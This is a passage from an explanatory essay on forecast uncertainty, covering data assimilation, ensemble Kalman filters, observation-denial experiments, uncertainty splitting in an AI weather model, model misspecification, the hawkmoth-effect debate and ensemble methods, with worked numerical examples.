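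Several sensors spread across the same grid box would reduce representation error, because their average approaches the box average. A finer model would also reduce it, but a more accurate barometer or gas monitor wouldn't. Janjić and colleagues' definition of representation error also includes errors in the formulas that convert a model's temperature and humidity into the radiation a satellite should detect. More satellites of the same type would repeat those errors.

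More or better sensors could reduce much of this uncertainty, so that part is epistemic for a forecaster who can still choose the sensors. Once the inputs are fixed, a longer record helps the forecaster estimate the usual size of the errors from noise and gaps, but not reduce them. Both kinds of error are then aleatoric, if the test is whether more data of the same kind would help. The mismatch between a point measurement and a grid box becomes aleatoric only if the grid is fixed too.

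### Combining a reading with a forecast

Data assimilation combines measurements with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state. This estimate is called the analysis. The Kalman update is the simplest form of data assimilation.

Suppose that the earlier forecast for a weather station is 10 °C, with an error variance B of 4, so its typical error is 2 °C. The thermometer there reads 12 °C, with an error variance R of 1. The analysis moves part of the way from the forecast to the reading:

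analysis = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

If the two errors are independent, the error variance of the analysis is (1 − K)²B + K²R. This is smallest when

K = B / (B + R) = 4 / 5 = 0.8

The analysis is therefore 11.6 °C. Its variance is (1 − K)B = 0.8, which is lower than that of either the forecast or the thermometer.

A town some distance away has no thermometer. The forecast there also has a variance of 4, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those at the station. When the forecast is too cold at the station, it tends to be too cold in the town as well, by half as much on average. The covariance of the two errors is 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, so the value of K for the town is 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4. The reading raises the estimate for the town by 0.8 °C and leaves a variance of

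4 − 2² / (4 + 1) = 3.2

A perfect thermometer at the station would lower this only to 3, because the station's temperature is only weakly correlated with the town's. An ordinary thermometer in the town would lower it from 3.2 to about 0.76. When gaps cause most of the uncertainty, an ordinary sensor where the forecast is needed reduces it far more than an excellent sensor elsewhere.

The calculated variance depends on B, R and the correlation, but not on the reading. If the forecaster has the correlation wrong, no single reading will correct the variance. Suppose the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.9 when it is really 0.5. The assumed covariance is 3.6, so K is 0.72 and the calculated variance is 4 − 3.6² / 5, or about 1.4. But the actual error variance for any K is

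4 − 2K × (true covariance) + 5K²

which here comes to 3.7. The forecaster expects a typical error of 1.2 °C in the town and gets one of 1.9 °C.

| Assumed correlation | True correlation | Calculated variance | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 6.6 |

When the true correlation is zero, using the thermometer makes the estimate for the town worse than the original forecast, which had a variance of 4, but the analysis appears to have improved. Assuming too weak a correlation is safer. It wastes some of the information in the reading but doesn't make the analysis overconfident.

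Errors that sensors share have a similar effect. Two thermometers at the station, each with an error variance of 1, would reduce the variance there from 4 to 0.44 if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the forecaster ignores it, the forecaster still calculates 0.44, but the true variance is 0.76.

### From the analysis to the forecast

A model with billions of variables has too many correlations to specify by hand, so an ensemble Kalman filter estimates them from an ensemble of short forecasts. If the members that are warm at the station also tend to be warm in the town, the filter treats errors at the two places as correlated. In a common version, the filter then makes a copy of the readings for each member, adds random errors of the expected size to each copy, and uses it to update that member. The spread of the updated members represents the uncertainty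 of the analysis. The forecaster runs every member forward to the time of the next readings and repeats the process.

The forecast therefore starts with a wider spread where there are fewer sensors. It also carries information from earlier observations into poorly observed areas. For example, air that passed over a dense network yesterday may be over the ocean today, where there are few instruments.

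Small ensembles produce correlations by chance. With 50 members, the estimated correlation between two unrelated places is typically about 0.14 in size, and with 20 members about 0.23. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that this makes the calculated variance too small and the estimate of the state worse, as the last rows of the table above show. The usual remedy is localisation, which multiplies each estimated correlation by a factor that shrinks with distance. Many systems also use inflation, which moves the members further from their mean, because the filter tends to underestimate uncertainty when the ensemble is small (*The Ensemble Kalman Filter*, 2017).

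Repeated inflation can make the ensemble's spread unrealistically large where there are no readings (*Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations*, 2011). In areas with many readings, each update pulls the members back together. The same ensemble could therefore be overconfident over Europe and underconfident over the Southern Ocean.

ECMWF runs an ensemble of data assimilations. Each member is a complete analysis, produced by searching for the starting state whose short forecast best fits the observations over a 12-hour window. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*, the members differ because the system perturbs the observations, the forecast model, and surface conditions such as soil moisture and sea temperature. These differences should resemble the errors of the analysis, and ECMWF uses them to create the starting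 states of its ensemble forecasts.

This works only if the perturbations are the right size, and they are still too small. Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components*, report that ECMWF multiplied the spread by 1.34 before using it to weight the forecast against new observations. The ensemble forecasts also needed extra starting perturbations. One suspected cause of the small spread is that the system ignores errors shared by neighbouring satellite measurements. This is the same mistake as in the two-thermometer example.

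### Taking sensors away

Forecasters can measure how much a type of sensor contributes by withholding its data, rerunning the analyses and forecasts, and comparing the results. Healy and colleagues explain why these denial experiments often show small effects. If the earlier forecast and each of ten observations have the same error variance, and all the errors are independent, losing one observation raises the typical error of the analysis by about 5%, and adding an eleventh lowers it by about 4%. Real networks are much larger. Adding one more AMSU-A, a satellite instrument that measures microwaves, reduces the error of five-day forecasts by about 0.5%, and it takes about 500 forecasts to distinguish that from chaotic variation.

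An observation reduces forecast error more where sensors are sparse. Healy and colleagues traced reductions in short-range forecast error back to individual observations and found that a report from a surface station in the Pacific Islands contributes more than four times as much as one from the United States or Europe.

The result of a denial experiment also depends on what the forecasts are compared with. ECMWF researchers withheld all conventional observations, such as those from balloons, aircraft and ground stations, and measured the error of 12-hour wind forecasts. The error appeared to rise by 40% when they compared the forecasts with the operational analysis, but it rose by only 10% when they compared them with observations. Forecasts that use the same sensors as the operational analysis tend to share its errors, so comparing them with it makes them look more accurate than they are.

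In *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system* (2019), Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan withheld different types of observations over eight months. Conventional observations and microwave measurements contributed most to ECMWF's main scores, and infrared instruments made the system more robust. Withholding any of the satellite instruments also generally made the analysis worse in *FuXiWeather2* (2026), an AI system that learns to estimate the state of the atmosphere from satellite data.

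### Separating observation error from model error

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the observations and how much from the model. They began with Aardvark Weather, which *Aardvark weather* (2024) presents as the first AI system to forecast from raw observations without a conventional model at prediction time. Aardvark uses about a tenth as many observations as conventional systems have available. An encoder turns them into an analysis, a processor steps that analysis forward a day at a time, and a decoder produces forecasts for individual stations. The original system gives a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty.

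Almeida and colleagues added random noise to the encoder, and the network learned from the observations how much to add, so it could add more where they were sparse or poor. They also used dropout in the processor, which switches off a new random selection of about 5% of it at each step. They trained the system on weather from 2007 to 2017, with ERA5 as the reference and a score that rewards accuracy and a realistic spread.

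For each forecast they drew seven noisy analyses and ran the processor seven times from each, for a total of 49 members. Differences between the seven group averages measure the encoder's contribution to the variance, and differences within the groups measure dropout's contribution. In tests on 337 forecasts from 2018, the average of the members had 11% less error than the original Aardvark. The spread–skill ratio was 1.03 on day 1 and 0.93 on day 10, so the total spread was about right. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was still more accurate, especially on the first day.

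The encoder's share of the variance fell from 13% on day 1 to 4% by day 10, because the encoder adds noise only at the start while dropout adds new variation every day. By this measure, model error accounts for almost all of the uncertainty in a ten-day forecast. The encoder's small share on day 1 is surprising, as Almeida and colleagues acknowledge, because uncertainty about the starting state dominates conventional ensembles at that point.

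A denial experiment tested the split between the encoder's variance and the dropout variance by withholding observations from the encoder. If the encoder's variance represents observation uncertainty, it should grow when the encoder loses an instrument, and the dropout variance shouldn't. Without data from IASI, an infrared satellite instrument that measures temperature and humidity at different heights, the encoder's variance rose by 66–84% over days 1 to 4 and was still 42% higher on day 10. Withholding balloon measurements changed both variances by about 1% or less.

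The total variance hardly moved without IASI, changing by between −3% and +4%. The encoder's part was so small on day 1 that even an 84% rise would have added only 11% to the total, and the dropout part shrank by up to 10%, which offset much of that increase. Almeida and colleagues would have counted a rise in the dropout part as a failure of their test, so they weren't troubled by the fall. But a 10% fall in the larger part is about the same amount of variance as the rise in the smaller one, so the two parts are less independent than they look when compared by percentage. The total spread matters more to users than the split, and if losing IASI made the forecasts worse, users could hardly have told from the total.

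The balloon result seems to conflict with ECMWF's experiments, where conventional observations were among the most important. The likely reason is that Aardvark makes little use of its balloon data. A denial experiment measures how much a particular system relies on an instrument, which may be much less than the instrument could contribute.

### Why the encoder's share is a lower bound

Almeida and colleagues describe the encoder's share as a lower bound on the contribution of the observations, because their method of dividing the variance counts any interaction between encoder noise and dropout in the dropout share. They also suggest that the learned noise may be too small. Before the processor has run, all the spread comes from the encoder, and the spread–skill ratio is 0.60. Variance is the square of spread, so the encoder produced only about 36% of the variance needed to match its errors.

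A day later the ratio was 1.03, even though the encoder had produced too little spread. The processor had learned from noisy analyses, and its training rewarded a total spread that matched the total error. Dropout could therefore add the spread that the encoder had left out, and some uncertainty about the starting state was counted as model uncertainty.

To estimate the effect of this compensation, Almeida and colleagues used a version of the system whose components they had trained separately. They trained another processor for it on analyses without noise, so that it would not learn to compensate. The encoder's share on day 1 rose from 14% to 25%, but from day 5 onwards its shares with the two processors were within 2 percentage points of each other. The new ensemble was less skilful at short lead times.

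These arguments support a lower bound on uncertainty about the starting state, but some of that uncertainty comes from encoders that make poor use of good observations. Almeida and colleagues' training reduced the error of the average analysis by 14% with the same observations, so the sensors can't have caused that part of the error. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the analyses of current AI systems, including Aardvark, have about twice the error of ERA5, and they traced much of the excess in HealDA to overfitting. Twenty years of weather contain only about 7,300 days, few enough for a large network to memorise some of the global patterns. They recommend more training data, which could reduce the error without any change to the sensors, so part of the encoder's uncertainty is epistemic.

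The split also depends on how researchers build and measure the ensemble. *Towards Disentangling Predictive Uncertainty in End-to-End AI Weather Forecasts*, by Almeida, Otero and Ma, had reported preliminary results in April 2026 in which encoder noise contributed more of the spread than dropout. Those results came from an earlier version of the system, with separate ensembles for the two sources.

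### Is observation uncertainty aleatoric?

Almeida and colleagues call the encoder's part of the uncertainty approximately aleatoric and the dropout part approximately epistemic. They define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but also say that uncertainty from the observing system "points to the value of new or better-placed observations". They reconcile the two by treating the observing system as fixed. Their practical reason, given in their April poster, is that training on more data can't remove noise and gaps in the observations.

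Researchers disagree about whether measurement error is aleatoric or epistemic. *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections* (2024) counts it as aleatoric, along with natural climate variability. *Uncertainty in marine weather routing* (2019) follows a marine engineering convention that counts errors in collecting data as epistemic.

A developer who can retrain a network but can't launch a satellite can reasonably call the uncertainty from sparse sensors "aleatoric", because training can't recover what the sensors failed to record. But the label is misleading for a weather service deciding whether to pay for more stations in the Pacific, because it implies that nothing can reduce the uncertainty, when a new station would. Almeida and colleagues propose using their method to plan observing networks, and for that purpose the encoder's part of the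 uncertainty should count as epistemic to the extent that new sensors would reduce it. "Observation uncertainty" would be a safer name, since it identifies the source without implying that the uncertainty can't be reduced.

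## What happens when the model is wrong?

A forecaster with perfect sensors and unlimited past observations would still make errors if the model were misspecified. Philosophers of climate science usually call this structural model error, and more data can make it harder to notice.

### Certainty about the least bad setting

Bayesian updating only ranks the settings of a model against each other. Suppose that it rains on half of all days in some town. A forecaster there considers only two possibilities, a 30% daily chance of rain and an 80% chance, and begins by thinking them equally likely. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, the odds in favour of 30% are

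(0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰) / (0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰) = (0.21 / 0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1

The forecaster is now almost certain of a number that is wrong by 20 percentage points. Fifty wet days is more than four standard deviations above the number expected from a 30% chance. A simple comparison with the record would expose the problem, but the updating does not include one.

The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a setting θ, this is the average of

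ln(true probability of the outcome) − ln(probability under θ)

over the outcomes that really occur. Call it D(θ). After n independent observations, the odds of setting A over setting B grow roughly as e^(n[D(B) − D(A)]). In the rain example the difference in D is only 0.136 per day, but over 100 days it multiplies up to the odds above.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the settings with the smallest D. When the model is correct, the smallest D is zero and the posterior concentrates on the truth. A misspecified model's posterior concentrates just as firmly, but on the least bad setting, where D is still above zero. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed in 2012 that this posterior still takes its usual bell shape and narrows as data accumulate. However, its width is generally wrong, even as a measure of uncertainty about which setting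 is the least bad.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that y is exactly x², with no noise, and that the forecaster observes y at values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster's model is a straight line plus random noise of unknown size. With enough data, the posterior settles on the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

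slope = (1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/3 − 1/4) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

The line has to pass through the mean point (1/2, 1/3), so its intercept is −1/6. At x = 1, the line y = x − 1/6 gives 0.83, but the true value is 1, an error of 0.17. At x = 2, it gives 1.83, but the true value is 4, an error of 2.17.

The noise term absorbs the gap between the line and the curve. The average squared gap from x = 0 to x = 1 is 1/180, so the fitted noise has a standard deviation of about 0.075. The forecaster would report this as aleatoric uncertainty, although the data contain no randomness. The epistemic part, from uncertainty about the slope and intercept, shrinks with the square root of the number of points, n. For a forecast at x = 2, it is about 0.39/√n.

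| Data points | Epistemic part (standard deviation) | Aleatoric part (standard deviation) | Actual error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.075 | about 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0039 | 0.075 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.075 | 2.17 |

With a million points the error is 29 times the total standard deviation, yet a forecaster who trusts the model has every reason to think more data would not help. The example also illustrates Kleijn and van der Vaart's result. If many forecasters each drew a random sample, their slopes would vary by 0.32/√n, but each would calculate an uncertainty of 0.26/√n, which is 20% too small.

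Between x = 0 and x = 1, the forecast looks well calibrated. About 96% of the true values lie within two standard deviations of the line, close to the 95% expected from normally distributed noise. The fault appears only when the forecaster plots the errors against x. The line is too high everywhere between about x = 0.21 and x = 0.79 and too low elsewhere, whereas real noise would scatter the values on both sides of the line throughout.

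### Adding a discrepancy term

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that forecasters should include the model's error in the statistics as an unknown function of its own:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy function δ is the gap between reality and the model at its best setting. In this method, the forecaster gives δ a Gaussian-process prior, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, and estimates it together with θ. The forecaster can then attribute misfit to δ instead of treating it all as noise, and uncertainty about δ counts as epistemic.

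The difficulty is that the data only constrain the sum of the model and the discrepancy. In the straight-line example, all of these add up to x²:

- the line x − 1/6, with discrepancy x² − x + 1/6
- the line 2x − 1, with discrepancy (x − 1)²
- the flat line 0, with discrepancy x²

Observations between 0 and 1 can't distinguish between combinations of line and discrepancy that have the same sum, however many observations there are. This doesn't harm forecasts inside that range, because they depend only on the sum. To forecast at x = 2, the forecaster has to know how the discrepancy continues. Under a typical Gaussian-process prior, the expected discrepancy returns towards zero far from the data, so the forecast returns towards whichever line the forecaster started with. The width of its error bars comes mostly from the prior.

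In *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan fitted a wrong model to data from a simulated machine. The model assumed that work done is proportional to effort, with an unknown efficiency. The machine's true efficiency was 0.65 at low effort, but friction reduced its output increasingly as effort grew. Without a discrepancy term to represent the difference between the model and reality, the estimate settled near 0.57, and more data only made the analyst more confident in it. Adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior corrected the predictions within the range of the data but not the efficiency estimate. They recovered the true value only by building in realistic knowledge of friction, such as that it removes no output at zero effort and more as effort rises.

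A discrepancy term works best when the forecaster already understands roughly how the model is wrong. Without that understanding, using one is still better than ignoring the model's error, because it stops the error bars from shrinking to zero.

### Models with the same ancestors

Another remedy is to build several models with different structures and see how far they disagree. The biologist Richard Levins summed up the idea in 1966 as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Harris writes in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still dispute what the slogan means and whether it is true. The answer depends largely on what "independent" means.

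Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 1 °C, and the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ. The variance between the models is then 1 − ρ on average, and the error variance of their mean forecast is ρ + (1 − ρ)/10.

| Correlation between errors | Typical spread of the models (°C) | Typical error of their average (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

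As the errors become more alike, the models agree more closely and their average gets worse. Adding models doesn't help much. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would leave a typical error of 0.77 °C. In the extreme case, ten forecasters each fit a straight line to their own sample from the curve x². They would agree almost perfectly on the value at x = 2 and all be wrong by about 2.17.

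Climate models share errors because modelling groups borrow code from one another, use similar formulas for clouds, and tune their models to the same observations. They also face the same limits on computing power. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, describes global climate models whose grid boxes were about 100 km wide at best. These models couldn't represent the Andes realistically or resolve clouds, and some left out southern Florida. Another model on the same grid would have most of these faults too.

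Shared errors also undermine discrepancy terms that forecasters estimate by comparing one model with others. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth raised this objection to UKCP09, a set of detailed projections of Britain's climate. They compared it to predicting the orbit of Mercury from Newton's laws, which are slightly wrong close to the Sun, and correcting the result with other Newtonian models. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, points out that the same example shows a shared error can be too small to matter. After a century, the Newtonian error in Mercury's position is about one-fortieth of the apparent width of the Moon, which hardly anyone would notice.

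### Checking against held-out data

The most direct test is to hold back some data, fit the model to the rest, and compare its forecasts with the held-out data. The result depends heavily on which data are held out. If the straight-line forecaster holds out a random tenth of the points between 0 and 1, the line will miss them by about 0.075 on average, which matches the error its noise term implies, so the test would not reveal a problem.

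Now suppose the forecaster fits the line only to points below x = 0.8 and tests it on the rest. The best line becomes 0.8x − 0.107, with a noise term of 0.048. At x = 1 it misses by 0.31, more than six times the noise term. This test works because it resembles the forecaster's actual task of predicting beyond the data. Even so, the forecaster can learn only that the line fails at x = 1, not how the true curve behaves at x = 2.

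Held-out checks are the best of these remedies when forecasting conditions similar to those in the data, because they don't require a theory of how the model is wrong. They are weakest when forecasting conditions that nobody has yet observed.

### A slightly wrong model of a chaotic system

The straight line goes badly wrong only when the forecaster leaves the range of the data, but a model of a chaotic system can go wrong even within that range. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with an imaginary fish pond. Laplace's demon, who knows everything, has two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but can measure the fish population only approximately. The Freshman has the same imperfect measurements and a slightly wrong equation.

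Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman predicts next week's population with the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

r′ = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule is

r′ = (1 − ε) 4r(1 − r) + ε (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴)

with ε = 0.1. The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. In fact, if M is the Freshman's prediction, the true rule simplifies to M − 0.02 M(1 − M). But when both start from exactly 0.2, they separate as follows:

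| Week | Freshman's rule | True rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 |

Errors in the logistic map double each week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week would grow to about 0.64 after seven doublings, and the model adds a new error every week. Sensitive dependence amplifies these errors just as it amplifies measurement errors.

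Frigg and colleagues are mainly interested in what happens to probabilities. They gave each apprentice the same ensemble of 1,024 starting populations and counted how many members fell into each of 32 equal bands. The two ensembles overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely overlapped by week 8. The Senior Apprentice's ensemble still covered the true population, while the Freshman's gave almost no probability to it and high probability to populations that didn't occur.

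Bradley and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 different starting points. At week 8, the Freshman's probabilities were in line with the Senior Apprentice's in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half were about as bad as the first example. The researchers describe the results as roughly a third bad, a third less dramatically wrong and a third fairly close. The two ensembles overlap again by about week 16, once both have spread out to the pond's long-run distribution. The Freshman does worst partway through the forecast, when the errors have had time to grow but the ensemble is still narrow enough to give confident probabilities.

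Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, led to large losses when used to set betting odds. Frigg and colleagues imagined that the Freshman opened a casino with these odds. Nine gamblers with £1,000 each followed a fixed rule, such as always betting on outcomes that the casino rated between 1 in 16 and 1 in 8. None knew anything that the casino didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven had multiplied their money at least tenfold. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and reran the game from 2,048 starting points, it always went bankrupt, usually within a few rounds and at the latest after about 40. Bradley and colleagues report that the gamblers made no consistently large gains when the casino used a correct model.

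Some of this damage comes from relying too heavily on the ensemble. If no member falls in a band, Frigg and colleagues give that band a probability of 1 in 32,768 when they compare the two distributions. A casino that set its odds this way would owe £32,768 on a winning £1 bet on an empty band. A more cautious Freshman would mix in some of the pond's long-run average before quoting odds, which would make the forecasts less sharp but the losses smaller.

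### The hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues argue that a small structural error can ruin a model's forecasts. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect, and consider it the more serious of the two. A forecaster with a perfect model can deal with an uncertain starting state by running an ensemble, but Frigg and colleagues see no comparable way to deal with a wrong equation.

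Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability to extend their argument beyond fish. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories the same, apart from some continuous stretching. Most flows on two-dimensional surfaces have this property, but in 1966 Stephen Smale showed that some systems in higher dimensions have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume structural instability until they can show otherwise. They acknowledge that the last step, from instability to misleading probabilities, is plausible but not proven.

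Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that structural instability is much weaker than chaos. In a chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state leads to a distant one, and the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they separate. A system is structurally unstable if there are models arbitrarily close to it with a different pattern of trajectories. Those models' forecasts might differ by a trivial amount, or only after a very long time. The definition doesn't include forecast error or probability, so Smale's theorem can't show that a typical small model error is harmful. Nabergall and colleagues add that the standard definition doesn't apply to the logistic map, because the map sends two different populations, such as 0.3 and 0.7, to the same value.

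They also prove two theorems to show that the two fish equations are not close. In the first, they show that a modeller can mix a small amount of any function into an equation and keep the one-week error as small as desired. The models within 0.005 of the logistic map therefore include some that diverge from it quickly and others that follow it closely forever. They argue that we can learn nothing from one example of fast divergence about the errors that weather and climate modellers actually make.

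The other theorem concerns polynomials, such as the fish equations. Infinitely many polynomials have large coefficients but stay close to zero everywhere between 0 and 1. For example, x²(1 − x)² never exceeds 1/16 in that range but equals 4 at x = 2. A large change to a formula can therefore look small if the modeller only checks its values between 0 and 1. Nabergall and colleagues make an error in their algebra for the fish pond, placing the largest gap between the two rules at r = 0.5, where the rules agree, but this doesn't affect the theorem.

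These theorems weaken the example less than Nabergall and colleagues suggest. A fish population can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the polynomials' behavior outside it doesn't matter. The theorem about mixing functions shows which errors are possible but not how common each one is, a weakness they also find in Smale's result. Because the logistic map doubles errors each week, it would be surprising if most errors of 0.005 were harmless to an eight-week forecast. But the reply does refute the inference from this map to nonlinear models in general.

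In *Structural Chaos* (2015), Mayo-Wilson tried to give the hawkmoth effect the precise definition it lacked. Under this definition, a set of models is structurally chaotic if models arbitrarily close to the true one can lead from the same starting state to any region of the possible states. Mayo-Wilson proved that this holds whenever the true model is continuous and chaotic and the set includes every model that the data can't distinguish from it. But such a set contains odd models, including ones that jump at isolated points. Mayo-Wilson accepts that the result is then an instance of the problem of induction, that past observations are always compatible with many futures.

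Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail. They restate their claim in conditional form, saying that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to give probabilities fit for making decisions. The 2014 paper opened with a broader claim about any nonlinear model with "only the slightest" structural error. The conditional version is easier to defend, but it leaves open which weather and climate models meet the condition and how long it takes for the limit to apply.

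### Daily forecasts and projections for 2080

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Lam (2021) observes in *Climate modelling and structural stability* that both accept that structural error can be a real worry and disagree mainly about how widely that worry applies. Nabergall and colleagues themselves say that model error often damages weather forecasts more than uncertainty about the starting state does. One of their examples is Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted that the storm would reach New York, while the ensemble of the US weather service's prediction centres predicted that it would head out to sea.

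Dethier argues that we should ask whether a conclusion would survive the changes to the model that the evidence leaves open, rather than whether the system is chaotic. If a thermometer might be off by a degree or two, a reading of −5 °C is still good evidence that it is freezing outside, but a reading of −1 °C is not. The solar system is chaotic, but the distance between nearby trajectories takes about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can ignore the chaos when they predict next year's eclipses. Small errors can also be ruinous without any chaos, as the straight line shows.

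That test has different results for weather and climate. Frigg and colleagues' claim that forecasters have no defence against a wrong equation seems too strong where forecasters learn outcomes quickly and often. In the fish pond, the true population is never above the Freshman's one-week forecast. A Freshman with accurate records would notice this and could correct the forecasts without knowing the true equation. Records of eight-week forecasts would also show that the ensemble was far too narrow. Weather services can compare forecasts with outcomes every day, and Guan and colleagues based their corrections to longer-range forecasts on this comparison. Such records show how often a model fails but not when it will fail next, and they contain few rare events.

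Nobody can build up a record like that for forecasts of the climate in 2080. There will be only one outcome, and greenhouse gas concentrations will by then be outside the range in which anyone has measured the weather, so the forecaster is like someone extending the line to x = 2. Past warming offers a partial test, but Bradley and colleagues note that leading climate models differ even in how well they reproduce the last century. Lam cites work by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton, who found that differences between models outweigh natural variability in forecasts of average temperature several decades ahead. For these forecasts, Frigg and colleagues are right that a modeller who offers precise probabilities should give some argument that the model's errors don't matter. That argument can come from physics or separate lines of evidence and doesn't have to be a proof of structural stability.

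The more precise a projection is, the more argument it needs to support it. According to Bradley and colleagues, UKCP09 gave a probability of 0.5 that London's rainfall would fall by 20–30% by 2080, on a grid fine enough to separate London from Oxford. A modest change in how the models treat clouds or storm tracks could alter that number. The projection that London will be warmer in 2080 than in 2000 could still hold even if the models had much larger errors. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith recommend that climate scientists add explicit judgements of how their models relate to the real climate. Those judgements are subjective, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the models match the climate exactly, which is also a subjective judgement.

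## How do forecasting systems represent each kind?

Forecasters use ensembles to represent uncertainty in the starting state, the small-scale motions and the model itself. Most methods vary something between ensemble members, but they differ in what they vary and in whether they draw its value once for the whole forecast or again at every step.

| Method | What varies between members | Timing of the draw | Usual label |
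|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed starting states | The estimate of today's weather | Once | Aleatoric in many weather papers, epistemic by source |
| Stochastic parameterisation | The effect of unresolved motions | Throughout the forecast | Aleatoric or epistemic |
| Perturbed parameters | Uncertain numbers in the model's formulas | Once | Epistemic |
| Several models | The whole model | Once | Epistemic |
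| Predicted variance | Nothing: a network outputs the variance | None | Aleatoric |
| Diffusion sampling | Noise that a network turns into weather | Every step | Aleatoric |
| Noise fed into a network | A short list of random numbers | Every step | Aleatoric |
| Bayesian weights | The network's parameters | Once | Epistemic |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network are switched off | Usually every step | Epistemic or forecast noise |
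| Independently trained networks | The trained network | Once | Epistemic |

The timing of the draws matters because repeated draws partly cancel. Suppose an error in a model's evaporation formula typically shifts the sea temperature by 0.1 °C a day. If each member draws a new error every day, the typical shift after 25 days is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 °C, by the same arithmetic as the 100 coin tosses. If each member keeps the same error, the shift is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 °C. Repeated draws therefore suit something that changes from hour to hour, while a single draw suits a fixed number whose true value is unknown.

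### Physics-based ensembles

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) describes how ECMWF's physics-based ensemble perturbs both the starting states and the model. Some of the starting perturbations are the differences between each member of the ensemble of data assimilations and the average of those members. Forecasters add these differences to their best single analysis.

Other starting perturbations come from singular vectors, which are the small changes to the starting state that grow fastest over a set time. Suppose errors in one direction grow eightfold in two days while errors in another shrink by half. Starting errors of 1 in each direction then become 8 and 0.5, so almost all of the later error comes from the first. A starting state with billions of variables has far more directions than 50 ensemble members can cover, so forecasters use singular vectors to focus on those where errors grow fastest.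 Because singular vectors aren't a random sample of likely errors, the forecaster has to choose the size of these perturbations.

Stochastic parameterisation adds uncertainty during the forecast. A parameterisation is a formula or network that approximates the effects of processes too small for the model to resolve, such as the turbulence inside a thundercloud. An ordinary parameterisation always gives the same result for the same large-scale conditions, although real thunderclouds can behave differently under those conditions. The SPPT (stochastically perturbed parametrisation tendencies) scheme multiplies the result by 1 + r, where r is a random number that varies smoothly across the map and over time. If the parameterisations would warm a box of air by 2 °C a day, r = 0.3 raises that to 2.6 °C. If r didn't vary smoothly, the changes in neighbouring boxes would mostly cancel.

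It is unclear which kind of uncertainty SPPT represents. *Uncertainties in weather and climate modelling* describes stochastic parameterisations as injecting random variability, but counts simplifications in the treatment of unresolved processes as epistemic. Both descriptions are reasonable, because thunderclouds vary under the same large-scale conditions, and a forecaster who increases r until the ensemble's spread matches its errors is also compensating for faults in the formulas.

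A perturbed-parameter ensemble gives each member its own values for the model's uncertain parameters and keeps them fixed. Climate scientists use it to explore how the parameters affect long-term projections. It can't represent errors in the structure of the equations, so they use several different models for structural uncertainty. Those models can't be a random sample of all the models that might be right, and the more errors they share, the more their spread understates the uncertainty.

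### Predicted variances

A learned system can do without an ensemble and output a variance directly. For each forecast, a network gives a mean μ and a variance σ². Training commonly minimises the average of

ln σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

over past outcomes y. A large variance raises the first term, and a variance that is too small for the errors raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best σ² is the average squared error among similar cases. The network therefore learns how large its errors usually are, whatever caused them. Developers usually call this variance aleatoric, but the noise term of the straight line fitted to a curve was just such a variance, and there it consisted entirely of model error.

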